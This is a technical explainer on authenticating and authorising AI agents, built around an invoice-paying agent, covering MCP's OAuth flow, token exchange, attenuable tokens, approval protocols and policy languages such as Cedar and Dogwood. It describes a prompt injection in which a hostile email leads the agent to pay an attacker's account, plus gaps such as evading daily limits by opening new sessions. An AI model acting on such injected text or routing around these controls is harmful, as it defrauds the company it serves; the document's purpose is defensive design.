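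How to identify an agent is still an open question. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how loosely people had distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. NIST asks in a concept paper whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

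| One identity for each | What it adds to the log | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment (all copies of the invoice agent) | Separates the invoice agent from other programs | Cannot show which copy made a payment |
| Running copy | Shows which copy acted, so the company can isolate it | Rules must cover copies that come and go |
| Session (one continuous run) | Groups the actions of one run | One run may handle many invoices |
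| Task (one invoice) | Links each action to an invoice | Needs a new identity for every invoice |

One identity for the whole deployment is a sensible choice for the invoice agent, because all three copies need the same permissions. Each log entry can then record the copy, session and invoice separately. The checking agent needs its own identity because it must not be able to make payments. If the invoice agent starts a temporary helper with narrower permissions, that helper also needs its own identity.

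Carleton's draft also separates an agent's identifier from its other details. Each agent on a platform gets an identifier with no readable meaning, which stays the same if someone renames the agent and is never given to another agent. The agent's team and role are recorded separately, so a change of team doesn't break the link to its earlier actions. The service has to trust the platform only once and can then recognise new agents without registering each one. The draft is an early proposal, and many of its sections are still unwritten.

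A permanent identifier can also reveal too much. Flanagan warns that different services could use identifiers to connect one person's activities. This is a minor concern for an agent that pays a company's bills, but a serious one for a personal agent that books medical appointments and looks for a new job.

### A valid identity and a hostile email

SPIRE does not protect against the email with the changed bank details, because the payment request comes from the right process on the right machine.

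SpruceID compares prompt injection to a presentation attack, in which someone fools a biometric sensor with a fake, such as a mask held up to a face scanner. Both use hostile input to deceive a system, but only the presentation attack makes the system mistake one person for another. In a prompt injection, the payment service still identifies the agent correctly.

Giving the agent its own identity does limit who can request a payment. If the payment service accepts requests only from the invoice agent, the same email sent to the checking agent cannot directly trigger a payment. Investigators could also see from the log that the agent, not a clerk, made the request, but they would need the email and the model's output to find out why.

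## Delegating a user's authority to an agent

The purchase-order server can tell from the SPIRE certificate that its caller is the invoice agent, but not whether a clerk asked the agent to look up an order, or which orders she may see. The clerk could give the agent her password, but then the agent could do everything she can.

OAuth lets a user delegate part of her authority to an agent. She approves a request, and a trusted authorisation server gives the agent an access token. The token is a time-limited credential that specifies what its holder may do on a service. It contains one or more scopes, which are labels for classes of operations, such as `orders:read`.

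### How an agent gets a token for an MCP server

Suppose the agent has no token for the purchase-order server yet. Under the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, it gets one through the following steps, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out:

1. The agent sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and normally includes the address of its metadata, a public document about the server. The refusal can also name the scope the agent needs.
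2. The agent reads the metadata, which lists at least one authorisation server, and chooses one.
3. The agent downloads the authorisation server's own metadata and records the issuer, which is that server's official address.
4. The agent opens the clerk's browser at the authorisation server. The request contains the agent's client ID, the scope it wants and a `resource` parameter with the address of the purchase-order server.
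5. The clerk logs in, reads the agent's name on a consent page and approves. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
6. The agent checks that the code came from the issuer it recorded, then exchanges the code for an access token.
7. The agent repeats its first request with the token. The server checks the token and returns the order.

The issuer check prevents a mix-up attack. An agent that uses many MCP servers also deals with many authorisation servers, and an attacker may run one of them. Without the check, the attacker could trick the agent into sending them a code issued by an honest server. The recorded issuer must be genuine, so the agent also checks the metadata in step 3. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which the agent must reject a document at `attacker.example` that names `honest.example`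 as its issuer.

The check still has a gap because the specification only recommends that authorisation servers include their issuer with the code. If a server omits the issuer and has never advertised support for it, the agent continues without checking. The next revision is likely to make the issuer mandatory.

A separate mechanism called PKCE protects the code against theft. The agent generates a random secret and sends a hash of it in step 4 and the secret itself in step 6. Someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the secret. An agent must refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

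The client ID can come from several places. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* gives priority to registering the agent in advance, which suits a company that runs both the agent and the authorisation server. If the agent and server have no prior relationship, the agent's maker publishes a small document with the agent's name and return addresses, and the document's web address serves as the client ID. The authorisation server downloads the document and checks that the details match.

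MCP now deprecates dynamic registration, in which agents register themselves automatically, and this method replaces it. The method depends on *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a specification that was still an IETF draft in July 2026. On a personal computer, another program can pose as an agent that receives its authorisation code at a local address, and the agent's metadata document cannot prevent this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends an extra warning on the consent page.

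*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements to authorisation in the July revision, including the issuer check, and describes them all as established OAuth practice. The revision therefore changed less than its list of new rules suggests, and a company that already runs an OAuth server can reuse much of its existing setup.

### Asking for more, and acting without a user

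An agent may find halfway through a task that its token is too narrow. If the invoice agent tries to correct an order with a token for `orders:read`, the server should refuse with status code 403 and list the missing scope, such as `orders:write`. The agent then requests a broader token from the authorisation server. With this process, called step-up authorisation, the clerk doesn't have to approve in advance every scope the agent might need.

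When the agent makes a step-up request, it asks for its old scopes as well as the new one so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. The token can therefore accumulate permissions during a long task. Prompt injection can also trigger a step-up request by making the model attempt an action that the server refuses. The clerk would then see a genuine consent page for a permission that only the attacker needs.

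Her approval may also last longer than she expects. An authorisation server can issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens without asking her again. Tabata considers refresh tokens useful for long-running agents, but a thief who copies one may be able to keep renewing access after the first access token has expired.

Sometimes the agent has no user to ask, as when the invoice agent pays small invoices by itself. Here, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent request a token in its own name and authenticate with a short-lived credential, such as its SPIFFE certificate, instead of a stored password. The company has to decide in advance what the agent may do, because nobody will see a consent page.

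### Servers without this protection

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server that anyone on the network can call without a token may still comply with the specification. Servers that offer authorisation over HTTP should follow the steps above.

The agent program can also start a server on its own machine and reach it through standard input and output. Such a server should take its credentials from its environment, usually from variables that the operator sets, rather than use this OAuth process. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous revision, had the same rules. If the company runs its purchase-order server this way, it again faces the problems of static keys and needs a vault or short-lived credentials to deal with them.

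*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. This cannot be true of MCP servers in general, since some in Astrix's survey used OAuth tokens, but it suggests that an optional authentication rule achieves little where operators leave authentication off.

### One token for one server

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The invoice agent has to send its token to the purchase-order server, so whoever controls that server has a copy. If the payment service accepted every valid token from the company's authorisation server, a malicious purchase-order server could use a token with broad scopes to make a payment.

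A token's audience prevents this. It names the service that should accept the token, and every other service must reject the token. The `resource` parameter asks the authorisation server to set the audience to the purchase-order server. Agents must always send this parameter, but some authorisation servers ignore it. The MCP server must still check that a token was meant for it, so the company should test that each server rejects a valid token issued for another.

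The purchase-order server must not pass the agent's token on either. If it needs to call a separate order database, Model Context Protocol requires it to obtain another token from the authorisation server responsible for that database. If it forwarded the agent's token instead, the database would have to accept tokens meant for another service, which would remove the protection of the audience restriction. The database would also have difficulty distinguishing the agent's requests from the server's.

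An MCP server that connects its users to an outside service can also become a confused deputy. Suppose the server has one fixed client ID at a code-hosting site, and a developer has already approved it there. An attacker registers their own program with the MCP server and sends the developer a link that starts the login. Because the developer has already approved the client ID, the site may skip its consent page, and the attacker receives the resulting authorisation code. The MCP server must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered program before contacting the outside site.

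### From the clerk to the checking agent

The invoice agent sends each invoice to the checking agent, which has to read the matching purchase order. The invoice agent cannot simply hand over its token, because the token might also permit other work, and the server would not detect that a different agent was using it.

Token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, solves this. The invoice agent first obtains a token whose audience is the checking agent. The checking agent sends that token to the authorisation server with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token for the purchase-order server. If the company's rules allow it, the authorisation server issues one with contents like these:

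```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "aud": "https://orders.company.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "spiffe://company.example/finance/checking-agent",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796461500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/checking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry is a claim, a statement that the authorisation server vouches for with its signature.

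| Claim | Meaning | May the server use it to decide on access? |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorisation server that issued the token | Yes |
| `sub` | The clerk, on whose behalf the agents act | Yes |
| `aud` | The only service that should accept the token | Yes |
| `client_id` | The agent that obtained the token | Yes |
| `scope` | The permitted class of operations | Yes |
| `exp` | The time at which the token expires | Yes |
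| Outer `act` | The agent acting now | Yes |
| Inner `act` | An agent that acted earlier | No, for information only |

The restriction in the last row matters if the company wants the purchase-order server to refuse any request that has passed through an outside firm's agent. RFC 8693 doesn't allow a service to base that decision on an inner `act` claim, so the authorisation server has to apply the rule earlier, when an agent asks for the exchange.

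RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no `act` claim and the agent looks exactly like the clerk. Anyone reading the logs is then again unable to tell the two apart. The standard also does not guarantee that each new token is narrower than the last, because the authorisation server sets the scopes by its own rules.

ZeroID, an open-source identity service from the company Highflame, adds such a rule for chains of agents. Each agent has its own identity and delegates work through a token exchange. The new token identifies the agent doing the work, the agent that delegated it and the person or system that authorised the task. ZeroID narrows the scopes at each step, so an agent cannot receive a permission that the delegating agent lacked. When the invoice agent holds only `orders:read`, the checking agent cannot obtain `payments:write` through it, even if an injected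 instruction makes the checking agent request that scope.

Token exchange can record the original chain of authorisation in nested `act` claims, if the authorisation server includes them. Prakash objects that it leaves no such record, which is true of impersonation. The `act` claims depend on the authorisation server because the agents in the chain don't sign their own steps, so someone who took over the server could invent a chain.

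If an outside firm runs the checking agent and protects it with its own authorisation server, the company's token won't work there. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a cross-domain grant. The invoice agent exchanges its token at the company's authorisation server for a signed grant addressed to the firm's server, then presents the grant there and receives a token for the checking agent. The two servers must already trust each other. When one company buys many online services, a variant uses the clerk's existing login with a shared identity provider, so she doesn't log in again for each service.

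### Tokens that their holder can narrow

With token exchange, every handoff requires a call to the authorisation server. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let an agent narrow its own token offline. This narrowing, called attenuation, lets the agent pass on less authority than it holds, but never more.

Researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced Macaroons in 2014. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short value. Nobody can produce the value without the key or work back from the value to the key. Suppose the purchase-order server issues a Macaroon for reading orders, and the invoice agent limits it to one order before passing it on:

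```text
s0 = HMAC(root key, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order = 1183")
```

The invoice agent receives the identifier, the first restriction and `s1`. It uses `s1` as the key to add the second restriction, then sends the checking agent the identifier, both restrictions and `s2`. The checking agent cannot remove the limit to order 1183 because it would need `s1`, which it cannot calculate from `s2`. The purchase-order server has the root key, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result with `s2` and test each restriction against the request.

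Anyone who can check a Macaroon this way can also create one, because both tasks need the root key. Prakash regards this as a serious limitation. It matters little when only the issuing service checks the token, but more when ten services share the key. A restriction can be any condition that the service can test, and the original paper used expiry times as an example, so Prakash underestimates the format in considering restrictions too simple for time limits and budgets.

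Biscuit replaces the shared key with digital signatures. The issuer signs a first block that contains the basic permissions and a fresh public key. The holder receives the matching private key and can use it to sign another block, which adds restrictions and contains the next public key. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain, so it cannot forge tokens. The blocks contain rules in Datalog, a small logic language, and the service checks the request against all of them.

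| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority | Authorisation server | Any holder | Any holder |
| What a service needs to check a signed token | Authorisation server's public key | Root key | Issuer's public key |
| Can that service forge one? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the issuer learn of each handoff? | Yes | No | No |

With token exchange, the authorisation server can refuse or record a handoff, but every agent depends on that server being available. For the invoice agent and its checker, token exchange is simpler and works with the OAuth servers that MCP is already designed to use. Offline narrowing is more attractive when agents start many short-lived helpers or when work passes through several companies. In every case, the agent that narrows a token keeps its own broader one, so attenuation limits the damage a recipient can do but doesn't protect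 against an attack on the sender.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. Each agent in a chain adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows its permissions and gives a reason for the handoff. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a block with a hash of the result and its cost. Prakash recommends sending the token in its own header so it can work alongside MCP's OAuth tokens.

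AIP adds negligible delay. In ten test runs with two agents and a real language model, it took 2.4 milliseconds out of an average of 2.7 seconds. The security test is less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts, 100 for each of six attacks, while ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two attacks broke rules that AIP itself introduces, which limit the number of handoffs and require a reason for each. None of the six covered an agent that misuses a permission it really has, a problem that Prakash says a token cannot solve.

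Several unrelated proposals share the name AIP. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026) is an Internet-Draft of the same project. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) combines authentication with policy enforcement, while *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes decentralised identity and delegation. *OpenA2A AIP* (Fane, 2026) adds a qualifier to the abbreviation because other drafts use it too. If a product advertises support for AIP, the buyer has to find out which AIP it supports.

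### One payment approved, any payment permitted

Suppose the clerk tells the invoice agent to pay 4,200 euros to one supplier for order 1183. The authorisation server issues a token for the payment service with the scope `payments:write`, valid for an hour. Then the agent reads the hostile email and requests a payment of 4,800 euros to the attacker's account.

The token passes the payment service's checks because its signature is genuine, its audience is correct and its scope covers payments. But the authorisation server dropped the clerk's limits on supplier, amount and number of payments when it turned her instruction into a scope, so the payment service cannot recover them from the token.

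Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure in an agent that is authorised to send one summary to one person but receives general permission to send mail. They require that the user has approved every effect that the credentials and checks allow. The invoice agent's token fails this condition because `payments:write` allows a payment to any account. A complete record of the delegation chain wouldn't help, because every agent in the chain could hold the same broad scope.

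One possible fix is a narrower scope. MCP lets a server determine the required scope from a request's arguments, so a payment service could require a scope such as `payments:write:order-1183`. But the authorisation server would have to be able to interpret that scope, and creating a separate scope for every invoice soon becomes unmanageable.

OAuth has a better place for such limits. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets an agent ask for a structured permission:

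```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "order": "1183",
  "creditor_account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": "4200.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

The clerk can see these details on the consent page, and the payment service can refuse a request that doesn't match them. The service must also record that the agent has used the permission, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice within the hour. MCP does not list this extension among the standards it builds on, so the company would have to arrange support in its own services.

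The details in the permission request must also be correct. If the agent copies the account number from the email, even a narrowly scoped token will authorise the fraudulent payment. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover how to translate a task into a permission request. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that use a language model to choose scopes that match the task. One of them, CAPMAS, combines this with Macaroons, which cryptographically prevent later agents from widening the chosen scopes but do not ensure that the model chose well. For payments, the authorisation server should take the account number from the supplier register.

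Inside the payment service, a request may pass through several programs, any of which could leak the access token. Kasselman and colleagues suggest exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which records the amount and other details of one transaction and doesn't work as an access token. A thief could not use the transaction token to make a larger payment. The exchange protects the request within the service, but it cannot correct an account number that was wrong when the request arrived.

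### Approving a single operation

Even a detailed token gives the agent something to steal or misuse. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose that the agent should never hold a reusable credential at all. In their protocol, the user approves one exact operation, and a separate program called the custodian carries it out. For the invoice, this would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a transfer of 4,200 euros to a particular account for order 1183, in a fixed format.
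2. The clerk reads the proposal on her own device and approves it with a passkey or similar authenticator. Her signed grant covers a hash of the proposal and a fresh value from the custodian, and includes a key that unlocks the bank credential.
3. The custodian checks the grant, unlocks the credential, makes the transfer and returns only the result to the agent.

If the agent changes the account number, the hash no longer matches. The agent also cannot reuse the grant, because the custodian accepts each fresh value only once. Someone who copies the custodian's stored files gets an encrypted credential but not the key to decrypt it.

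Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protection against someone who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. None of the ten other designs they rate fully ties an approval to one operation, though SAGA and Agentic JWT, two protocols for delegation between agents, do so partly. The ratings use the team's own definitions, which suit the problem SUDP is designed to solve.

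AIP's tokens don't limit the invoice agent to one payment in the same way, although Prakash calls them "invocation-bound". AIP's simplest set of rules covers the permitted tools, a budget, the number of handoffs and an expiry time. The token sets the budget as a ceiling, but AIP doesn't add up what an agent has spent. An agent with a ceiling of 5,000 euros could therefore make several payments of 4,800 euros unless another part of the system tracked the total.

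SUDP's precision demands human attention. If the clerk had to approve all of a week's invoices on her phone, she might stop reading them. The protocol allows software to approve proposals instead, for instance a program that compares each one with the order and the supplier register. The protection is then only as good as that program's checks. The protocol also fails if a person approves a payment to the attacker's account, because the signature would authorise that payment.

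### When a click is not a grant

Payments over 5,000 euros need approval from the finance department. The easiest way to build this is a dialogue box in the agent's own interface with an "Approve" button. When a manager clicks it, the agent sends the payment with the token it already has.

Kasselman and colleagues do not accept such a click by itself as authorisation. The payment service receives only a request from a program that may not have asked anyone. A faulty or compromised agent program could skip the dialogue, or show the manager one account and pay another. An attacker who stole the token could pay without opening the interface. The click counts as authorisation only when the authorisation server ties it to a grant that services can verify.

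A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) supports this. To pay an invoice of 9,000 euros, the agent asks the authorisation server for permission. The server sends a notification to the manager's phone, which the agent does not control, and the manager approves or refuses there. The agent receives a token for the payment only if the manager approves. The agent's existing token must not cover payments of this size, or the agent could ignore a refusal.

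CIBA moves the decision to a safer place, but the token issued must still match what the manager saw. If the notification reads "Invoice agent requests payment access" and the token contains `payments:write`, the manager's genuine approval again permits any payment. The request should therefore include the order, account and amount as structured details for the phone to display and the payment service to enforce. Zhou and Zhang also recommend keeping the approved version of these details so that later checks apply the same limits.

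CIBA does not yet fully suit agents. Kasselman and colleagues note that it was designed for a program that begins by asking for approval, whereas an agent may discover in the middle of a task that it needs approval. They expect further work on the standards in this area.

Repeated prompts are also a problem, so Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for later calls that are part of the same decision. If the manager approves a payment of 9,000 euros and the bank requires it in two instalments, the agent shouldn't have to ask twice. But a change of account is a new decision, even if the supplier, order and total stay the same.

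## Writing the rules in a policy language

A detailed token can limit a single payment, but the company also needs a standing rule for which payments the invoice agent may make. The rule allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register and requires the finance department's approval for anything over 5,000 euros. The company could write this rule into the payment service's code, but in a policy language it fits in a short file that the finance department can read and other services can share. Some policy languages also let software check the rule for mistakes.

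AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language made only for authorisation. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine that companies also use for other jobs, such as checking server configurations. OpenFGA is an open-source authorisation service that stores relationships, such as which accounts are in the register. It follows the design of Zanzibar, Google's system for permissions in products such as Drive.

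### The payment rule in Cedar

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal making it, the action, the resource it affects and the context, which holds any other facts. For a payment, the principal is the invoice agent and the resource is the supplier's account. The context contains the amount and whether finance has approved the payment. The company's rule takes two statements:

```cedar
permit (
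  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource is Account
)
when { resource.inRegister };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource is Account
)
when { context.amountCents > 500000 }
unless { context.financeApproved };
```

The amounts are in cents because Cedar's basic number type holds only whole numbers, although *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) also describes a decimal type.

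According to AWS, Cedar denies a request unless at least one `permit` statement matches, and a matching `forbid` always overrides a matching `permit`. The order of the statements makes no difference. A payment of 4,200 euros to an approved supplier matches only the `permit`, so Cedar allows it. A payment of 6,000 euros to the same supplier without approval matches both statements, so the `forbid` blocks it. A payment of 100 euros to an unknown account matches neither, so Cedar denies it by default.

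The `forbid` statement doesn't name a particular principal, so if the company later lets a travel agent program make payments too, the 5,000-euro limit will apply to that program without any change to the statement.

Missing information can undo this protection. Cedar skips any statement that causes an error. If a request for 6,000 euros leaves out the `financeApproved` field, the `forbid` causes an error, so Cedar skips it and the `permit` lets the payment through. Putting the limit in the `permit` statement would be safer, because an error there leads to a denial.

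Cedar's validator can prevent such errors by comparing the policy with a schema, which lists the types of principal, action and resource, and the fields each request contains. If the schema marks `financeApproved` as optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. If the schema marks it as required, the company also has to check each request against the schema. According to Cedar's documentation, validation is optional, and the engine can run policies that fail it.

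The facts in the request must also come from a trustworthy source. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example policy for bulk discounts that uses a customer's tier from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, and an order quantity from the model's tool call. Cedar can limit the quantity but cannot verify it. If the invoice agent copied `financeApproved` from the model's output, an email claiming that finance had agreed could satisfy the rule. The payment service should get this value from the approval system and `inRegister` from the supplier register.

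### The same rule in Rego and OpenFGA

In Rego, the rule could look like this:

```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.principal == "invoice-agent"
  input.action == "pay"
  data.supplier_register[input.account]
  within_limit
}

within_limit if input.amount_cents <= 500000
within_limit if input.finance_approved == true
```

Here, `input` is the request and `data` is information the company has loaded into OPA. Every line inside the braces must hold, but only one of the two `within_limit` lines needs to. If the request leaves out `finance_approved`, the last line doesn't hold, so a payment of 6,000 euros still fails.

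In Rego, the policy author has to write some of what Cedar provides automatically. Without the `default` line, OPA would return no result for a refused payment, and the payment service would have to treat the missing result as a denial. Rego also doesn't automatically give prohibitions precedence, so an author who wants that writes a separate `deny` rule and makes `allow` depend on it. But a Rego policy can return more than a yes or no, such as a list of reasons for a refusal.

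An OpenFGA model describes types of object and how they can relate to each other:

```text
model
  schema 1.1

type agent

type register
  relations
    define payer: [agent with within_limit]

type account
  relations
    define listed_in: [register]
    define can_pay: payer from listed_in

condition within_limit(amount_cents: int, finance_approved: bool) {
  amount_cents <= 500000 || finance_approved
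}
```

The company then records that the invoice agent is a payer for the supplier register, and which accounts are listed in that register. The `can_pay` line combines these facts, so the agent may pay any listed account. When finance approves a new supplier, someone adds one relationship without changing the model.

Relationships alone cannot express the limit, because the agent and the account are related in the same way whatever the payment amount. In OpenFGA, the condition at the end of the model expresses it, and the payment service supplies the amount and the approval with each check.

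| Request | Cedar | Rego | OpenFGA without the condition | OpenFGA with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 euros to an approved supplier | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 6,000 euros to the same supplier, no approval | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| 100 euros to an unknown account | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The company could store each approval as a relationship between a manager and a payment. It would still need a condition or its own code to check the amount.

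### Checking every possible request

Three test requests show little about the millions of others the agent could make. Cedar's developers designed the language so that software can prove statements about every possible request.

Some of these proofs concern Cedar itself. The developers modelled Cedar in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They proved that a matching `forbid` always wins and that Cedar denies a request when no `permit` matches. They also proved that a policy that passes the validator cannot fail because of a missing field or a value of the wrong type, as long as the request fits the schema. The engine that companies run is a separate program in Rust, so the developers compare its results with the Lean model's on large numbers of random inputs. Cutler and colleagues also describe random tests of the Rust code alone, such as printing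 a policy and checking that it reads back unchanged.

A correct engine can still enforce a bad policy. To check a policy, Cedar's symbolic compiler translates it into a formula, and a solver works out whether any values could make the formula true. The developers have proved in Lean that this translation is correct.

Suppose the company wants to know that the invoice agent can never pay more than 5,000 euros without approval. Let *r* mean that the account is in the register, *a* the amount in cents and *f* that finance has approved the payment:

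```text
The policy allows the payment:      r and not (a > 500000 and not f)
The payment breaks the property:    a > 500000 and not f
```

To violate the property, a payment that the policy allows would have to satisfy both lines. No payment can, because the first line rules out what the second requires. The solver therefore proves the property for every account and amount that Cedar can represent.

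If a property doesn't hold, the solver returns a counterexample. If the company had asked whether every permitted payment is greater than zero, the solver could have returned a payment of minus one cent to a registered account. The author would then know to add `context.amountCents > 0` to the `permit` statement.

AWS uses the same analysis to find statements that can never apply, statements that allow everything, and prohibitions that cancel a permission entirely. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one AWS example, a policy denies a discount on limited-edition products, and an author changes it to deny the discount only if the order also exceeds 200 units. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the extra condition looks stricter, because an order for 73 units now gets a discount that the old version denied.

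These results depend on the schema. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the schema has to represent the real requests faithfully, and that the analysis does not cover what the organisation intended. The solver cannot check whether 5,000 euros is the right limit or whether the supplier register is correct.

OPA has no built-in equivalent of this analysis. Policy authors can run automated tests, measure which lines the tests reach, and check field types against a schema. OPA can also evaluate part of a policy in advance and return the remaining conditions, for instance to build a database query. But Rego has many more functions than Cedar, including some that can fetch data over the network, so it is much harder to prove that a policy behaves a certain way for every request.

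From the relationships OpenFGA currently stores, an auditor could list every agent that may pay a certain account, or every account that the invoice agent may pay, given an amount and an approval status. This list is often what an auditor needs, and it uses the real supplier register. It may change as soon as someone adds a relationship, whereas Cedar's proof holds for any register.

### When two permitted payments break a rule

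Suppose the company also limits the agent's payments to 8,000 euros a day. The agent receives two genuine invoices for 4,200 euros each. Either payment alone is acceptable, but together they come to 8,400 euros. Cedar evaluates each request separately and always returns the same decision for the same request, so it allows both.

One solution is for the payment service to keep a running total and include it in the context. Cedar can then compare the total plus the new amount with the limit. The rule can still be analysed, but the service must keep the total correct.

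Dogwood, a language that AWS released as open source in 2026, extends Cedar with rules about an agent's earlier actions. Any valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood. A Dogwood rule can require that something happened within a certain time, count events or add up their values. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the interpreter evaluates these conditions using a log of events and passes the results to Cedar as context.

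AWS's agent platform, AgentCore, supports Dogwood. Based on the budget example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the invoice agent's daily limit would look roughly like this:

```text
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (p: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay"::request{
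          eventResource: resource,
          input.amountCents: cents
        } && tp(p)))) == spent
    && spent > 800000
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts of all payment requests from the last 24 hours, including the current one. The time point `p` distinguishes two payments of the same amount, so both count. The total is 4,200 euros after the first invoice and would be 8,400 after the second, so the engine blocks the second payment.

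The word `request` determines whether the cap holds when transfers run at the same time. AgentCore records a `request` event when it authorises a call and a `response` event when the call succeeds. InfoQ describes three simultaneous transfers of 2,000 dollars each under a cap of 5,000. If the rule adds up responses, all three pass because none has finished yet, but if it adds up requests, the engine denies the third. The drawback of adding up requests is that a payment the bank rejects still counts towards the limit.

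A rule for single-use approvals can have the same weakness. In AWS's version, an approval covers a transfer only if no other transfer has finished since the approval, so two transfers sent at the same moment could both use the same approval.

Another of AWS's rules helps against the email with the changed bank details. It permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned in the same session. If the invoice agent has to look up the supplier in the register before paying, the rule blocks a transfer to an account number that appears only in an email.

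AgentCore's daily limit has a more serious gap. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each rule considers only one session's history, and the caller chooses the session ID. An agent program that starts a new session for every invoice would never reach the limit. Changing the engine's temporal rules also ends the open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history. The 24-hour window is rolling, so it doesn't restart at midnight as a bank's daily limit might.

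Dogwood also gives up Cedar's main advantage, its automated analysis, which does not work on temporal conditions. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. The open-source interpreter is meant only for experiments, and a production system built around it needs a complete event log with trustworthy timestamps. Strands Box, an open-source agent sandbox that AWS released as a developer preview, includes a local Dogwood engine. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post about the sandbox's design, gives a $100 daily cap on a payment service as an example and accepts that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write.

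*Sapien* (2026) describes a language in which the policy writer instead specifies the permitted sequences of tool calls. The engine allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, match the start of a permitted sequence. For the invoice agent, the policy could require it to read an email, fetch the order, have it checked and then pay, with the same order number throughout. Sapien also allows conditions in ordinary language that a model evaluates, but hostile text might then influence the decision.

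### Policies that language models write

Few finance managers can write Cedar, but a language model could translate their instructions into it. AWS already offers this approach in Greenlight, a service that Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes as a preview. A model drafts policies from company documents and records of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules, and the company can see which past calls a change would have blocked.

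Three experiments from 2026 show how far policies drafted by models can be trusted. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked each draft for errors and contradictions, and other models judged whether it matched the original policy. The baseline was earlier work in which researchers had programmed 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

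The team then replayed recorded agent runs through the new policies. Even where the 23 rules were already in force, the policies blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on hostile ones. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the policies' broader coverage of the 88 rules. However, the policies blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A policy that denied every change would have done about as well on this measure, so the experiment doesn't show that the translation was accurate or that the agent could still do its job.

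In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy more directly. Their system first breaks the requirements into single conditions, which a reviewer approves. It uses these conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy. If the solver finds a request that the policy gets wrong, the system sends that request back to the model and tells it whether to tighten or loosen the policy.

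AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 178 of 200 tasks, while the same model working alone did so in 132. The model did much worse alone when it also had to write the schema. It correctly decided 109 of 316 access requests based on real requirements documents, compared with 268 for AutoCedar. For the healthcare documents, it often defined actions and resource types too broadly for the policy to make the necessary distinctions.

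AutoCedar failed 22 of the 200 tasks. It did not finish three of them. In the other 19, the policy met the target the system had calculated, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required the policy to allow something the correct policy denied. More checking by the solver would not have helped, because a reviewer had approved the wrong conditions. Vatsa and colleagues have yet to test the system with human reviewers.

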